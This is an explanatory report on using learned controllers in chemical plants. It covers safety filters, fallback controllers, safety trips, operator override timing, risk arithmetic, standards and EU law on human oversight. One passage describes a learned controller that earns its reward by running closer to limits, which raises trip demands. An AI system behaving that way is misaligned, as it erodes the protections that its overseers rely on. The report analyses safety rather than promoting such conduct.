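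Some reasons also take too long to check. An operator can compare a reading with a fixed alarm limit in seconds. Reading a 2,000-word chain of reasoning at 250 words a minute takes eight minutes, which is longer than the operator has with the small tank, and the operator would still have to check it against the plant. For urgent faults, one reading that would prove the diagnosis wrong is more useful than a complete explanation.

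### Predicting errors from the control system's logs

Software could also monitor the operator for signs of trouble. Researchers have mostly built aids to reduce errors rather than predicting them directly, according to *A Comprehensive Review of Human Error in Risk-Informed Decision Making* (2025). Amazu and colleagues tried to predict errors directly in their August 2025 analysis of the formaldehyde plant experiment. They wanted to use records that a control system already keeps, because eye trackers and electrode caps are too intrusive for daily work.

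Amazu and colleagues' best model was a Bayesian network in which each input depends on the outcome and at most one other input. The inputs included the number of alarms, how many the participant acknowledged, how many process screens they opened, their response time, the type of fault and the type of support. The researchers repeatedly fitted the model to part of the data and tested it on the rest. It classified 89.5% of runs correctly and identified 77.8% of the failures, and 83.8% of its failure predictions were correct.

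A model that always predicted success would have been right for about 72% of the test runs. The actual model is clearly better than that, but its predictions depend less on the operator's behaviour than one might infer from the figures. The number of alarms and the type of fault were by far the most informative inputs, while reaction time added nothing. A participant who lets the pressure fall also sets off more alarms, so the alarm count is partly a result of the failure it is supposed to predict.

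The model is also static and uses totals for a whole run, which are not available while an operator still has time to recover. Failures would also be much rarer in a working plant. If 1% of upsets ended in failure and the model's error rates stayed the same, only about 12% of its warnings would be right.

Adding participants' own ratings of workload and awareness did not improve prediction. A regression that included them was 84% accurate, compared with 86% for one based on the logs alone. Low awareness was strongly associated with failure, but participants filled in the questionnaire after the run, when many would have known how it had gone.

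Abbas and colleagues tried to follow the operator's state second by second. They used a hidden Markov model, which assumes that a changing situation is always in one of a few states that cannot be observed directly. If *q<sub>t</sub>* is the state and *x<sub>t</sub>* the logged data at time *t*, the model gives

$$P(x_{1:T},q_{1:T})=P(q_1)P(x_1\mid q_1)\prod_{t=2}^{T}P(q_t\mid q_{t-1})P(x_t\mid q_t)$$

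The model multiplies the chance of moving from one state to the next by the chance of seeing the logged data in that next state. The data included process readings, alarms and actions such as opening a procedure. The software identified three states. Abbas and colleagues compared these with the outcomes and found that one, the warning state, appeared in runs that ended in failure. In the hardest scenario, they report 95.8% accuracy and a warning state that appeared well before the failure.

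That figure is weaker evidence than Amazu and colleagues' lower one. The study had 47 participants across both groups, and the paper does not report testing the model on people whose data it had not already used. A model can match a small set of known outcomes very well and still fail on a new operator. The warning state may also reflect the plant's condition more than the operator's. Abbas and colleagues acknowledge that they have not established how the state relates to workload or awareness, which would require comparison with eye tracking, brain activity or questionnaires.

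Measuring workload has proved difficult. Amazu and colleagues cite a nuclear simulator study by Braarud and colleagues in which a model classified workload from speech, alarms and operators' actions. It was 61% accurate for crews and about 72% accurate when the researchers trained it for a single operator.

Abbas and colleagues suggest using predictions to prompt the operator, inform a supervisor, or offer to automate part of the task. A false prediction would interrupt an operator who was coping, and a supervisor might treat it as a judgement of the operator's competence. For now, the logs are more useful for review after an upset. If several crews open six screens to find one valve, engineers can improve the display without deciding what state the operators were in.

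### Errors that develop over months

Nearly all these experiments lasted hours or days. *Evaluating Algorithm-Assisted Human Decision-Making over Repeated Algorithm Exposure* (Wang and Baiocchi, 2026) reviewed 274 randomised trials of algorithmic assistance, more than half of them in medicine. Only 51 dealt with the possibility that people's behaviour changes as they keep using the aid.

Wang and Baiocchi divide the total effect τ at a given time into two parts:

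$$\tau_t=\delta_t+\Delta_t$$

The immediate effect δ is the difference the aid makes on first use. The habituation effect Δ is the further change that comes from continued use. Suppose advice raises the share of upsets that crews handle correctly by 10 percentage points on the first day, but after six months crews check the advice less and lose 7 of those points. The remaining benefit is 3 points, but a one-day experiment would measure 10.

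Habituation can also help, because operators may learn when the aid is reliable. Short experiments can therefore overstate automation bias as well as understate it. Manzey and colleagues' students saw their first wrong diagnosis after about two hours, before they could learn the aid's weaknesses, whereas an operator may see the first one after a year of correct advice. The second experiment found no significant difference between 5 and 20 correct diagnoses, but this is little evidence of what 2,000 would do.

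A third quantity, the skilling effect, is the difference between people who have just lost the aid and people who never had it, so it measures the loss of skill that worries Bainbridge. Wang and Baiocchi propose separating these effects by having some people use the aid throughout, some never use it, and others start or stop at different times.

A single refinery has too few crews for such a trial, and serious upsets are too rare to compare. Several sites with the same software could run it together on their training simulators. For instance, they could give each crew a wrong diagnosis in its first month and different ones after six months and a year. They should also include correct but surprising advice, because a crew that rejects everything would otherwise get a perfect score.

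## Safety limits, human override and the rules that require them

A learned controller will sometimes choose a bad action, and an operator will sometimes fail to catch it. Whether an accident follows depends on the plant's other protections. Engineers can limit the values that the software sends, check each action before it reaches a valve, hand control to a simpler controller, and keep a separate safety system that shuts the process down. The operator's override also protects the plant, but only when there is time to use it.

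These protections are still needed even with better testing. *Assuring Learning-Enabled Cyber-Physical Systems with Foundation Models* (2026) argues that no testing or verification before installation can guarantee that a learned system will encounter only situations its designers anticipated.

### Fixed limits on outputs

The simplest protection is a few lines of ordinary code between the learned controller and the valve:

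$$u=\min\big(\max(u_L,\,u_{\min}),\,u_{\max}\big)$$

Here *u<sub>L</sub>* is the value that the learned controller proposes and *u* is the value that reaches the valve. With limits of 0 and 7 cubic metres an hour on the methanol tank's nitrogen flow, the code reduces a proposed flow of 56 to 7. Engineers can test this code completely, and it needs no model of the plant.

Limiting the controller's output assumes that every value inside the limits is safe in every state and for any length of time, which is rarely true. A nitrogen flow of 7 is right for a tank that has lost pressure, but in the small tank with 10 cubic metres of gas it raises the pressure from the bottom of the safe range to the top in about three minutes. A flow of zero is harmless while the pump is off but can destroy the tank within minutes while the pump is running. Limits of 3.5 and 4.5 would make both errors take effect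 much more slowly, but the controller could do little to restore pressure in a tank that was losing it.

Engineers often also limit how fast the output can change. This slows good actions as much as bad ones. If the flow can rise by only 0.5 cubic metres per hour each minute, going from zero to 5.6 cubic metres per hour takes about 11 minutes, which is longer than the seven minutes available for the small tank.

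### Filters that replace unsafe actions

A safety filter takes the state of the plant into account. As *Robust Predictive Output-Feedback Safety Filter for Uncertain Nonlinear Control Systems* (2022) defines it, the filter changes an unsafe action as little as possible, so that the plant stays within a set of safe states. One common form solves

$$\min_{u}\,(u-u_L)^2\quad\text{subject to}\quad h(x_{k+1})\ge(1-\gamma)\,h(x_k)$$

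where *x<sub>k</sub>* is the state of the plant at step *k*, *h* is the margin left before a limit, and γ is the largest share of that margin that the plant may use up in one step. A proposal that meets the condition passes through unchanged.

In an example with the small tank, the upper pressure limit is 102,600 pascals, each step lasts one minute and γ is 0.2. The pump removes 4 cubic metres an hour, and each cubic metre an hour of nitrogen flow above that rate raises the pressure by about 170 pascals a minute. At 101,200 pascals the margin is 1,400, so the pressure may rise by 0.2 × 1,400 = 280 pascals in the next minute. A proposed flow of 5.6 cubic metres an hour would raise it by about 270 pascals, so the filter allows it. At 102,100 pascals the margin is 500 and the permitted rise is 100, so the filter reduces the same proposed flow to about 4.6 cubic metres an hour.

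*A Decade of Learning-Based Control* (2026) explains that the safe set has to be invariant, meaning that a plant that starts inside it can always stay there. A tank at an acceptable pressure is outside the set if its nitrogen source has failed and the filter controls only the nitrogen valve, because no valve setting will hold the pressure. Finding the set can be hard. One classical method calculates it on a grid of possible states. With 100 values for each variable, three variables need a million points and six need a trillion, so the method suits a tank better than a refinery unit. A predictive filter avoids most of this work by planning a few steps ahead and accepting an action only if a safe path follows it.

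Every filter depends on its model, and Wabersich and Zeilinger (2021) warn in *Predictive control barrier functions* that minor deviations from the model's assumptions can make a predictive filter fail. The simpler filter on the tank has the same weakness. Suppose someone has turned the pump down to 2 cubic metres an hour, but the filter still assumes 4. At 102,100 pascals it allows a flow of 4.6, and the pressure rises by about 440 pascals in a minute instead of 100. The filter then measures a much smaller margin and cuts the flow to about 4.1. That is still about twice what the pump removes, so the pressure passes the limit about ten seconds later.

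A predictive filter can also fail when no action satisfies its conditions, because it then has nothing to send to the valve. Wabersich and Zeilinger add a second calculation that always has a solution. It allows temporary breaches of the limits and steers the plant back to states where the original filter works. They demonstrated it on numerical examples, so its value on a plant with worn valves and noisy sensors is uncertain.

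### Switching to a proven controller

Another approach is to stop using the learned controller when the plant gets close to danger. *A Component-Based Simplex Architecture for High-Assurance Cyber-Physical Systems* (2017) describes Simplex, the standard design, which dates from the 1990s. An advanced controller runs the process while a decision module monitors it and can switch to a baseline controller. Engineers certify the decision module and the baseline in advance, but they don't have to certify the advanced controller. On the methanol tank, the baseline could be the PID loop that previously ran the nitrogen valve.

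The decision module has to switch early enough for the baseline to recover. Suppose the tank's safety trip acts at 99,000 pascals and the PID loop needs a minute to take effect. If the learned controller has shut off the nitrogen, the small tank loses about 670 pascals in that minute, so the module has to switch at about 99,700 pascals or above. Switching at a much higher pressure would be safer but would interrupt the learned controller more often. Jäger, Friedrich and colleagues (2026), in *Context-dependent Runtime Construction of Safe Regions of Attraction*, point out that the learned controller's freedom depends on how precisely engineers know the states from which the baseline can recover. They also note that the alternative, safety filters, can cause chattering. In a plant, this rapid back-and-forth would wear out valves.

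Switching to the PID loop helps only if the learned controller is the problem. If the nitrogen source has failed, the PID loop opens a valve that delivers no nitrogen. If the pressure sensor reads too high, the learned controller, the decision module and the PID loop can all act on the false reading. The handover can also disturb the plant. While the learned controller moves the valve, the idle PID loop's integral term may keep accumulating error, which makes the valve jump when the loop takes over. Engineers prevent this by making the idle loop track the valve's actual position.

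Experts disagree about how much proof the baseline needs. *Run Time Assurance for Safety-Critical Systems* (2021) describes one school that demands thorough verification of the baseline, the monitor and the switching logic, and another that makes no assumptions about the baseline. Mehmood, Sheikhi and colleagues (2021) take the second approach in *The Black-Box Simplex Architecture for Runtime Assurance of Autonomous CPS*. They replace advance proof of the baseline with checks during operation, and they prove that the whole system stays safe even though both controllers may sometimes issue unsafe commands. This matters most for systems with no simple controller to fall back on, such as the groups of aircraft in one of their case studies, whereas most process plants already have a baseline that has been in service for years.

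The control system also needs a rule for when the learned controller may take over again from the baseline. In traditional designs, according to *Neural Simplex Architecture* (Phan, Grosu and colleagues, 2019), the baseline stays in control permanently after a switch. Their version can switch back, and it retrains the neural network during operation to correct the behaviour that caused the problem. They tried it on systems such as a ground rover and an artificial pancreas. Chemical plant operators should be more cautious about switching back, because engineers will not have tested the retrained controller.

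Most published tests of these designs involve robots, vehicles or aircraft. Language-model agents that act through a checker and a fallback have a similar structure, and *GURU* (2026) applies it to a hierarchy of agents. In *GURU*, learned agents make proposals, validated programs form the trusted tier, and a rules engine decides between the two.

### The separate safety system

A safety instrumented system needs no information about the learned controller. On the methanol tank, it only has to detect that the pressure has fallen to 99,000 pascals and stop the pump. This works only if its own sensor is right, the pump stops, and stopping the pump makes the tank safe.

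Its typical failure is a hidden one. A pressure switch can stick and give no sign of it until an upset or a test. If λ is the rate of such hidden failures and *T* the time between tests, the average probability that the system fails when the plant needs it is roughly

$$\text{PFD}\approx\frac{\lambda T}{2}$$

Equipment that develops a hidden fault once in 50 years on average has a failure rate λ of 0.02 a year. It fails about one time in a hundred when needed if it is tested every year, and about one time in fifty if it is tested every two years.

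A learned controller can weaken this protection without altering it. A controller that earns its reward by running closer to a limit may cause more trips, and the system could fail each time it has to trip. Staff who tire of trips may also bypass the system. Even a successful trip carries risk, because the plant then has to start up again, and the Texas City explosion happened during a start-up.

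### When an override is real

An operator's override protects the plant only if the operator can finish using it before the process reaches its limit. Counted from the alarm, the condition is

$$t_{\text{notice}}+t_{\text{understand}}+t_{\text{decide}}+t_{\text{act}}+t_{\text{process}}<t_{\text{limit}}$$

The fifth term, which is easy to forget, is the time the plant takes to respond after the operator acts correctly. The table gives an invented but plausible time budget for a failed nitrogen source on the small tank, with an alarm at the bottom of the safe pressure range.

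| Step | Minutes |
|---|---|
| Notice the alarm | 0.5 |
| Understand that the source has failed | 2.5 |
| Decide to use the backup supply | 0.5 |
| Change over | 0.5 |
| Backup supply starts up | 2 |
| Total | 6 |
| Time until the tank is lost | 7 |

The operator has one minute to spare, which another alarm or a mistaken first diagnosis could easily use up. An operator who halves the pump's flow as soon as the alarm sounds has almost 14 minutes, so the best first action is often one that gives the operator more time. Software could also slow the pump automatically.

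The students' response times at the simulated formaldehyde plant give a rough check on these figures. Without advice, they took an average of 361 seconds from the start of the fault to the changeover. Adding two minutes for the backup to start brings the total to eight minutes, and the small tank, starting from the middle of its safe range, would be lost just before then. With advice, the total was about four and a half minutes. The average is too generous a test, because many people are slower and the plant must also be safe when they are on shift.

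Industry practice is more cautious than this budget. Tables that chemical companies use for risk calculations typically require at least ten minutes for a simple, documented action from the control room, and some entries use 40. Many nuclear plants are designed to need no operator action in the first 30 minutes of an accident. By these standards, the plant's risk calculations should not count on the operator to save the small tank, even though the operator can still try and will often succeed. The plant should install an automatic trip.

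Besides enough time, the operator needs a reading that does not come from the software that may be wrong, in order to notice a problem, and clear authority to stop the learned controller. A telephone call to ask permission, like those at Yokkaichi, could take one or two of the seven minutes. A written rule that anyone on shift may stop the controller without asking would make the call unnecessary.

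The stop command must also reach the plant by a route that still works if the learned controller's computer has frozen, and it must put the plant in a safe state. It should start the fallback, which might be the PID loop, a fixed nitrogen flow or a shutdown. A button that only holds the valves in position would leave the tank without nitrogen if the controller had just closed the nitrogen valve.

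### Calculating the risk with several layers

Engineers estimate the rate of accidents by multiplying the rate of upsets by the probability that each layer of protection fails. Suppose that a tank has one dangerous upset in ten years, the operator fails to correct one in ten, and the trip fails one time in a hundred:

$$f=0.1\times0.1\times0.01=0.0001$$

The tank has an accident about once in 10,000 years. The multiplication is valid only if the failures are independent. If the learned controller and the operator's alarm use the same sensor, a fault in that sensor can cause the upset and silence the alarm at once. The operator then gives no protection:

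$$f=0.1\times1\times0.01=0.001$$

The rate has risen tenfold, to once in 1,000 years, although the controller, the operator and the trip are each as reliable as before. Restoring the old rate would require a trip that fails only one time in a thousand.

A tenfold rise is the worst case for this arrangement, because it assumes that the shared sensor causes every upset. If β is the share of upsets that it causes, the rate is

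$$f=0.1\times\big[\beta+(1-\beta)\times0.1\big]\times0.01$$

With a β of 10%, the rate is 0.00019, nearly double the original. Sharing the sensor with the trip as well is far worse. If the sensor causes just 1% of upsets but disables both layers each time, the rate is

$$f=0.1\times\big[0.01+0.99\times0.1\times0.01\big]\approx0.0011$$

which is 11 times the original. This is the main reason to give the safety instrumented system its own sensors.

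Good automation can also shift risk from one factor to another. If a learned controller halves the number of upsets, but its operators fail to correct three in ten because they now seldom practise, the accident rate is 0.05 × 0.3 × 0.01, or 0.00015. This is 50% higher than before.

The operator's failure rate of one in ten is also about the best a plant can normally claim. IEC 61511, the international standard for safety instrumented systems in the process industries, lets a plant claim at most a tenfold reduction in risk from a protective layer in the ordinary control system, which most alarms pass through. To claim more, the plant must design and manage the alarm under the stricter rules for safety systems. Even a tenfold reduction requires an alarm independent of the cause of the hazard, a documented response, operator training and enough time to respond.

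The credit for a protection layer covers the whole chain from sensor to action, which limits what a learned detector can contribute. If a detector misses 10% of faults and the operator correctly handles 95% of the rest, the layer fails in 14.5% of cases, which is worse than one in ten. A safety filter on the same computer as the learned controller should not receive separate credit, because one crash can stop both.

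### What functional safety standards accept

IEC 61508 is the general standard for electronic safety systems, and IEC 61511 applies its approach to process plants. IEC 61508 sets four safety integrity levels. For a system that acts only on demand, level 1 means failing between one time in ten and one in a hundred, and each higher level is ten times stricter. A table of software techniques in the 2010 edition lists AI for correcting faults as "not recommended" at levels 2 to 4. A developer may still use the technique but has to justify it.

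Learned software fits the standard poorly because it calls for engineers to trace each part of a program to a written requirement. A neural network's behaviour comes from thousands or millions of fitted numbers, none of which implements a requirement on its own. Testing can only partly make up for this. To show with 95% confidence that a system fails on fewer than one in 100 demands, engineers need about 300 realistic demands without a failure. For fewer than one in 1,000, they need about 3,000. Only a simulator can supply that many, and simulated faults may differ from those in the plant.

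ISO/IEC's *Artificial intelligence — Functional safety and AI systems* (TR 5469, 2024) covers AI used inside a safety function, conventional safety functions that guard AI-controlled equipment, and AI used to design safety functions. The second arrangement is already normal practice, and the Yokkaichi column uses it. As a technical report, TR 5469 describes methods and risks but does not set requirements that a product must meet.

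A successor, TS 22440, is in preparation in three parts covering requirements, guidance and examples. The *New Work Item Proposal* from BSI, the British standards body, sets out much the same three situations for the guidance part. ISO/IEC registered the requirements part as a project in May 2024, and the examples part was still a committee draft when voting and comments closed on 11 April 2026. Plants therefore have no settled international standard yet for using machine learning inside a safety trip. The sensible course is to keep it out of the trip and let it control or advise, with conventional protection in place.

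### When European law requires human oversight

*Article 14* of the European Union's AI Act requires providers to design "high-risk" AI systems so that people can oversee them effectively while they are in use. These people must be able to understand the system's limits, detect malfunctions, interpret its output and disregard or reverse it. They must also be able to stop the system in a safe state and stay aware of automation bias. Oversight measures must match the system's risk, autonomy and setting.

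Article 14 does not require a person to approve each action of an industrial controller, so an operator on the loop could satisfy it. The article also sets no response time, so a stop button on the small tank could appear to comply even if the operator had too little time to press it. The word "effectively" gives a regulator grounds to object, but the article does not say how to measure effectiveness.

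Many control rooms fall outside the rule. The Act treats AI as high-risk when it is a safety component in running road traffic, critical digital networks, or water, gas, heat and power supplies. A power station can qualify, but the simulated formaldehyde plant would not. According to *Critical Infrastructure Spotlight*, the law firm McCann FitzGerald's summary of the Commission's draft guidelines, the authorities must also have designated the organisation using the system as a critical entity. A chemical plant could still come under the Act if its AI is a safety component of a product, such as pressure equipment, that needs an outside assessment.

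The European Union's *Regulation (EU) 2026/1744*, which took effect on 27 July 2026, postponed these duties and changed the definition of a safety component. For critical infrastructure, the duties now start on 2 December 2027 instead of 2 August 2026. For safety components of regulated products, they start on 2 August 2028. Machinery now follows its own sectoral rules, and the Commission must add matching AI requirements to those rules by 2 August 2028. Systems already in use by the relevant start date are exempt unless their design later changes significantly, but those intended for public authorities must comply by 2 August 2030. Plants that regularly retrain their models will need to find out when retraining counts as a significant design change.

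Under the new definition, a safety component is one that fulfils a safety function, or one whose failure endangers people or property. According to the recitals, which explain the law's purpose, software meant solely for optimisation or automation does not fulfil a safety function. A learned controller that only saves steam therefore seems not to meet the first part of the definition. It could still meet the second if a bad action could burst a tank. An independent safety system that reliably prevents this would strengthen the argument that the controller is not a safety component.

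The European Commission's *Critical Infrastructure* classifies an AI pressure sensor in a drinking-water system as high-risk, but not a tool that predicts maintenance on a gas pipeline with independent safety systems. AI that finds anomalies in grid data is high-risk if it supports decisions on matters such as shutdowns, but not if it finds them for an operator to check, so as to "enrich" the decision. This distinction is so narrow that an engineer could describe the same program either way. The examples come from draft guidelines that the Commission issued in May 2026 and opened to comments until 23 July, so the final version may make the distinction clearer.

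One of the Commission's reasons is also weak. It classes a system that warns grid operators of coming outages as not high-risk, partly because a false warning does not itself cause an outage, but a missed warning can contribute to one. When FirstEnergy's alarm software froze in 2003, operators received no alarms and took no action while lines failed, even though the software controlled no part of the grid. The Commission's better argument is that the warning is one precaution among several, which holds only as long as operators do not come to depend on it.

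Other laws apply in the meantime. *EU Postpones AI Regulations for Critical Infrastructure*, from the Bavarian innovation agency Bayern Innovativ, notes that network operators must still follow European rules on cyber security and the resilience of critical services, as well as energy law and technical safety requirements. Refineries and large chemical plants must also comply with the Seveso III Directive, which makes them responsible for preventing major accidents whatever software they use.

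### Official guidance and nuclear regulators

The most direct official advice for control rooms is *Principles for the Secure Integration of Artificial Intelligence in Operational Technology* (2025), voluntary guidance from CISA, the American cyber security and infrastructure agency, written with Australia's cyber security centre and seven other agencies. Operational technology means the computers and devices that control physical processes.

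It advises companies to limit AI's active control of a plant without a human in the loop, and warns that problems can escalate before operators notice them. It also says that AI such as large language models "almost certainly should not" make safety decisions in these settings. Companies should set thresholds at which a plant returns to conventional automation or manual control, and their safety and incident procedures should include ways to bypass or replace a failed AI system. They should also keep the ability to disable AI features that suppliers build into their equipment.

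CISA recommends that staff keep their manual skills and learn to check AI output against other evidence, such as a separate sensor or their own senses. Logs should record the AI's actions under its own identity, so that investigators can tell them from the operator's. The agencies also prefer designs that send data out of the control network without giving the AI a permanent connection back in. That suits AI that only detects or advises, but AI that moves valves needs a connection into the plant, which an attacker could try to use.

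The advice to keep a human in the loop makes sense for a new recovery plan, which an operator may have time to assess. It is less useful for a controller that adjusts a valve every few seconds, because the operator would approve hundreds of moves an hour without examining them. The guidance uses the word "limit" rather than "forbid", so it could allow a controller like Yokkaichi's if the controller has a narrow range and a working fallback.

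Nuclear regulators are more conservative. According to *GURU*, the NRC said in a 2024 assessment that it expects physics-based models in roles that matter for safety. In its strategic plan for AI, the NRC ranks uses from software that offers a person insight to full autonomy, and expects closer scrutiny of the more autonomous ones. In September 2024, the Canadian, British and American regulators published a joint paper on AI that builds on existing safety engineering and attention to human factors.

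*GURU* also describes the nuclear industry's main worry about digital equipment: every identical copy of a program contains the same faults. Two independent devices that each fail one time in 100 fail together one time in 10,000, but two copies of the same faulty program can fail together one time in 100, so the second copy adds no protection against those faults. The established defence is to use different designs. Two neural networks trained on the same plant records may share the same gaps even if their structures differ, so a learned detector is better paired with a simple method such as a flow balance.

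### Can the required overseer oversee?

Evidence from control rooms and laboratories gives reason to doubt that people can oversee automation, though laws and guidance that require human oversight assume they can. Long quiet periods make people poor monitors, a reliable system gives them little practice with failures, and many accept a wrong diagnosis even after opening the readings that contradict it. In *EU AI Act shines light on human oversight needs*, an article from the privacy professionals' association IAPP, one practitioner complains that too many people see human oversight as a panacea.

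The requirement to make overseers aware of automation bias is especially weak. In Manzey and colleagues' study, 43% of the students who had the aid followed the wrong diagnosis despite such a warning. *Automation bias in the AI Act* argues that the Act places the duty mainly on the provider, although the bias also depends on design and context, and that a duty of awareness would be hard for a regulator to enforce. A provider can print a warning in the manual, but it cannot decide how many units the plant assigns to one operator or how often that operator practises.

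Another risk is that the overseer mainly serves to take the blame. If correcting a failure takes six minutes and the operator had only four, an investigation could still record that a person was in charge and did not intervene.

These objections show that appointing an overseer proves very little about safety, but not that plants should remove the operator. A person can recognise a fault that no engineer modelled, and can send someone to look at a valve. Article 14 also presents oversight as a way to reduce risks that persist despite the Act's other requirements, so it does not make the operator a substitute for a missing safety trip.

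A plant can test how reliably its operators override the controller instead of assuming the usual failure rate of 0.1. It could make the learned controller fail without warning on a training simulator and count how often crews stop it in time. If six of 20 crews fail, the risk calculation should use an operator failure rate of about 0.3. Even 20 successes out of 20 would not establish a rate of 0.1, because crews that fail one time in ten would achieve that about 12% of the time. It takes 29 successes in a row to bring that chance below 5%. The test would still somewhat underestimate the failure rate, because crews on a simulator expect something to go wrong.

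## How to decide which operator tasks to automate

The oldest way to divide work between people and machines is to give each task to whichever does it better. This is a reasonable start, but plant managers also have to consider what the operator's job would become after automation and how serious a mistake would be.

### Fitts's list and its critics

In 1951 the psychologist Paul Fitts edited a report on air traffic control that included an 11-entry comparison of people and the machines of the day.

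| People did better at | Machines did better at |
|---|---|
| Detecting faint light or sound | Responding quickly and applying great force smoothly |
| Perceiving patterns of light or sound | Repetitive, routine tasks |
| Improvising and using flexible procedures | Storing information briefly and then erasing it |
| Storing a lot of information for a long time and recalling what is relevant | Deductive reasoning, including calculation |
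| Inductive reasoning | Doing many different things at once |
| Exercising judgement | |

Taken literally, the list implies that a designer should automate whatever the machine does better and leave the rest to people. Some entries in the left-hand column no longer hold because of machine learning. A neural network can find patterns across hundreds of measurements, and fitting any model to plant records is a form of inductive reasoning.

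Fitts and his co-authors expected something like this, according to de Winter and Dodou (2011) in *Why the Fitts list has persisted throughout the history of function allocation*. Writing 32 years before Bainbridge's ironies appeared, they said that nobody could foresee what machines would one day do. They urged great caution in assuming that people could monitor a complex automatic machine and take over when it broke down, and warned that pilots who relied on the autopilot might lose their manual skill. In 1962, Fitts himself called the list "trivial and somewhat misleading".

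Dekker and Woods (2002), in *MABA-MABA or Abracadabra?*, reject all such lists. (MABA-MABA stands for "men are better at, machines are better at".) These lists rest on the assumption that a machine can take over one task without changing the rest of the job. Dekker and Woods argue that automation transforms the work, so people have to change their skills and routines. On the methanol tank, for example, the operator now has to notice when the automatic controller fails and take over a process that nobody has been controlling by hand. They would ask how people and automation can work well together instead of who does what.

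An engineer has to choose whether to automate a task such as operating a valve. De Winter and Dodou make this point in defence of the Fitts list, which compares what people and machines do well, and add that the list describes fairly well what industries have automated. The list is useful for a first pass because it quickly rules out tasks that the software does badly. For the remaining tasks, the engineer should write down everything the operator will have to do after the change, including the new work of monitoring and taking over, and judge that whole job.

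Official methods have moved in this direction. *Allocation of Function Between Human and Engineered Systems* (2023), a guide from Britain's nuclear regulator, ONR, treats allocation as a process and sets out principles for using automation. The Norwegian research institute SINTEF (2025) has updated its method for reviewing control rooms to cover AI and meaningful human control.

### Criteria for a single task

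Engineers should first consider the time available, because it can rule out a human operator altogether. If an operator cannot notice, understand and act before the process reaches its limit, asking for approval only delays the action. More time makes a human check easier to include, but is not in itself a reason to give the task to a person. Engineers should base their estimates on a difficult shift, since an operator who can check one proposal in two minutes cannot check six in the same time.

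Whether to automate a task depends partly on how much harm a wrong action would do and whether it can be undone. A poor steam setting wastes money until someone corrects it. Pumping a product into the wrong tank may cost no more, but nobody can separate the two liquids again. The plant can let the software take reversible actions and judge them by their results, but it should check irreversible actions beforehand or give the software no access to the valves involved.

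A simulation or a flow balance can test some proposed actions in seconds, before they are carried out. If the test is reliable, it can do the work of a human approver without the risk of fatigue. For other actions, such as setting the nitrogen flow by hand, the only test is how the plant responds. The software or operator that takes such an action should also interpret the response.

Data and simulation have to cover the situations in which the software will be used. A plant can list those situations, such as each start-up, product change and known fault, and count the examples of each in its records and simulator. If a situation has no examples, the plant has no measured error rate for it and cannot compare the software with a person. The software may still handle that situation well, since a language model may reason sensibly about a fault that appears in no plant record.

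An approver also needs information that the software lacks. Suppose half of the software's mistakes come from faulty sensors and half from faulty reasoning. An operator who sees only the same sensor readings can catch at most the reasoning mistakes. With a separate gauge or a call to a field operator, they might also catch the mistakes caused by faulty sensors.

Finally, operators gradually lose their skill at a task once it is automated, which matters only if the plant will need that skill. The loss matters little if a conventional controller takes over when the software fails. If the operator is the fallback, they need regular practice, and a plant that cannot provide it should keep the task manual or build another fallback.

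These criteria can conflict. In an emergency, the short time to respond is a reason to automate, but the serious consequences of a mistake seem to be a reason to rely on a person. Simple arithmetic helps settle such cases.

### When a person's approval helps

Suppose software proposes actions, and a share *r* of them are right. An operator who must approve each one stops a share *d* of the wrong proposals but also rejects a share *w* of the right ones. Let *E* be the extra cost of carrying out a wrong action instead of stopping it, *R* the cost of rejecting a right one, and *L* the average cost of waiting for the operator's answer.

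Without approval, the average loss per proposal is (1 − *r*)*E*. With approval, the loss from wrong actions falls to (1 − *r*)(1 − *d*)*E*, but wrongful rejections add *rwR* and waiting adds *L*. Approval therefore pays when

$$(1-r)\,d\,E>r\,w\,R+L$$

Suppose software is right 98% of the time, and an operator catches 40% of its errors and rejects 5% of its good actions. Out of 1,000 proposals, 20 are wrong and the operator stops 8 of them. The other 980 are right and the operator rejects 49. If the delay causes no loss, requiring approval is worthwhile only when 8*E* is more than 49*R*, so the loss from an error (*E*) must be more than about six times the loss from a wrongful rejection (*R*).

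Better software raises this ratio steeply, because the operator has fewer errors to catch and more good actions to reject.

| Proposals that are right | Errors caught | Good actions rejected | Ratio of *E* to *R* above which approval pays |
|---|---|---|---|
| 90% | 40% | 5% | 1.1 |
| 98% | 40% | 5% | 6.1 |
| 99.8% | 40% | 5% | 62 |
| 99.8% | 10% | 5% | 250 |

The last row allows for operators who check less because the software is nearly always right.

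High stakes alone do not justify requiring operator approval, because rejecting the right remedy can destroy the small methanol tank just as carrying out a wrong one can. Whether approval helps depends on how well the operator does after rejecting a proposal. Assume that a right action always saves the tank, a wrong one always loses it, and the operator's own remedy works with probability *q*. Stopping a wrong action then raises the chance of saving the tank by *q*, and rejecting a right one lowers it by 1 − *q*. With the rates above, approval helps only if *q*/(1 − *q*) is more than 6.1, so the operator's own remedy has to work at least 86% of the time. An operator with an hour to spare might manage that, but one with seven minutes, some of them spent reading the proposal, probably would not.

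The inequality can also be used to identify cheaper options than approval, such as fixed limits. If a few extreme settings cause most of the cost of errors, a fixed limit can block them and reduce *E*, and checking for the remaining errors may no longer be worth an operator's time.

### Whether people and AI together beat the better of the two

Approval assumes that a person and software together will do better than the software alone. Researchers have tested this assumption many times, mostly outside control rooms. *When Are Combinations of Humans and AI Useful?* (Vaccaro, Almaatouq and Malone, 2024) combined the results of 106 experiments published between January 2020 and June 2023. It expressed each result as Hedges' *g*, the difference between two averages divided by the typical spread of individual scores. A *g* of 0.2 is a small effect and 0.8 a large one.

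On average, people with AI did better than people alone (*g* = 0.64) but worse than whichever of the two was better alone (*g* = −0.23). The combination beat both when people were better than the AI (*g* = 0.46), but did worse than the AI alone when the AI was better (*g* = −0.54). In one set of experiments that used the same design for several tasks, the AI spotted fake hotel reviews with 73% accuracy, people with 55% and the combination with 69%. In identifying birds, the AI was again 73% accurate, but people reached 81% and the combination 90%. Vaccaro and colleagues suggest that people who are good at a task are also good at judging when to trust the AI.

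The average loss may already have been shrinking in those older experiments. *Confirmation bias* (2025) notes that the analysis found no overall effect among the studies from 2022 and 2023. But the pattern has persisted with newer AI. In *AutoAnalysis*, Vaccaro, Almaatouq and Malone (2026) had AI agents search for and analyse experiments with generative AI, and their October run covered 420 papers. People with AI again did better than people alone (*g* = 0.53) but worse than the better of people alone and AI alone (*g* = −0.35). The estimate of this loss comes from only 54 experiments, and it shrinks to −0.20 when the unusual ones are left out.

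Combinations of a person and an AI did better when each handled different parts of the task (*p* = 0.031). In the earlier analysis, only three experiments had fixed such a division in advance, and they gave no clear result. The first finding supports allocating a control room's work task by task, so that operator and software do not both make every decision. This evidence is tentative because the experiments with divided work may have differed in other ways too.

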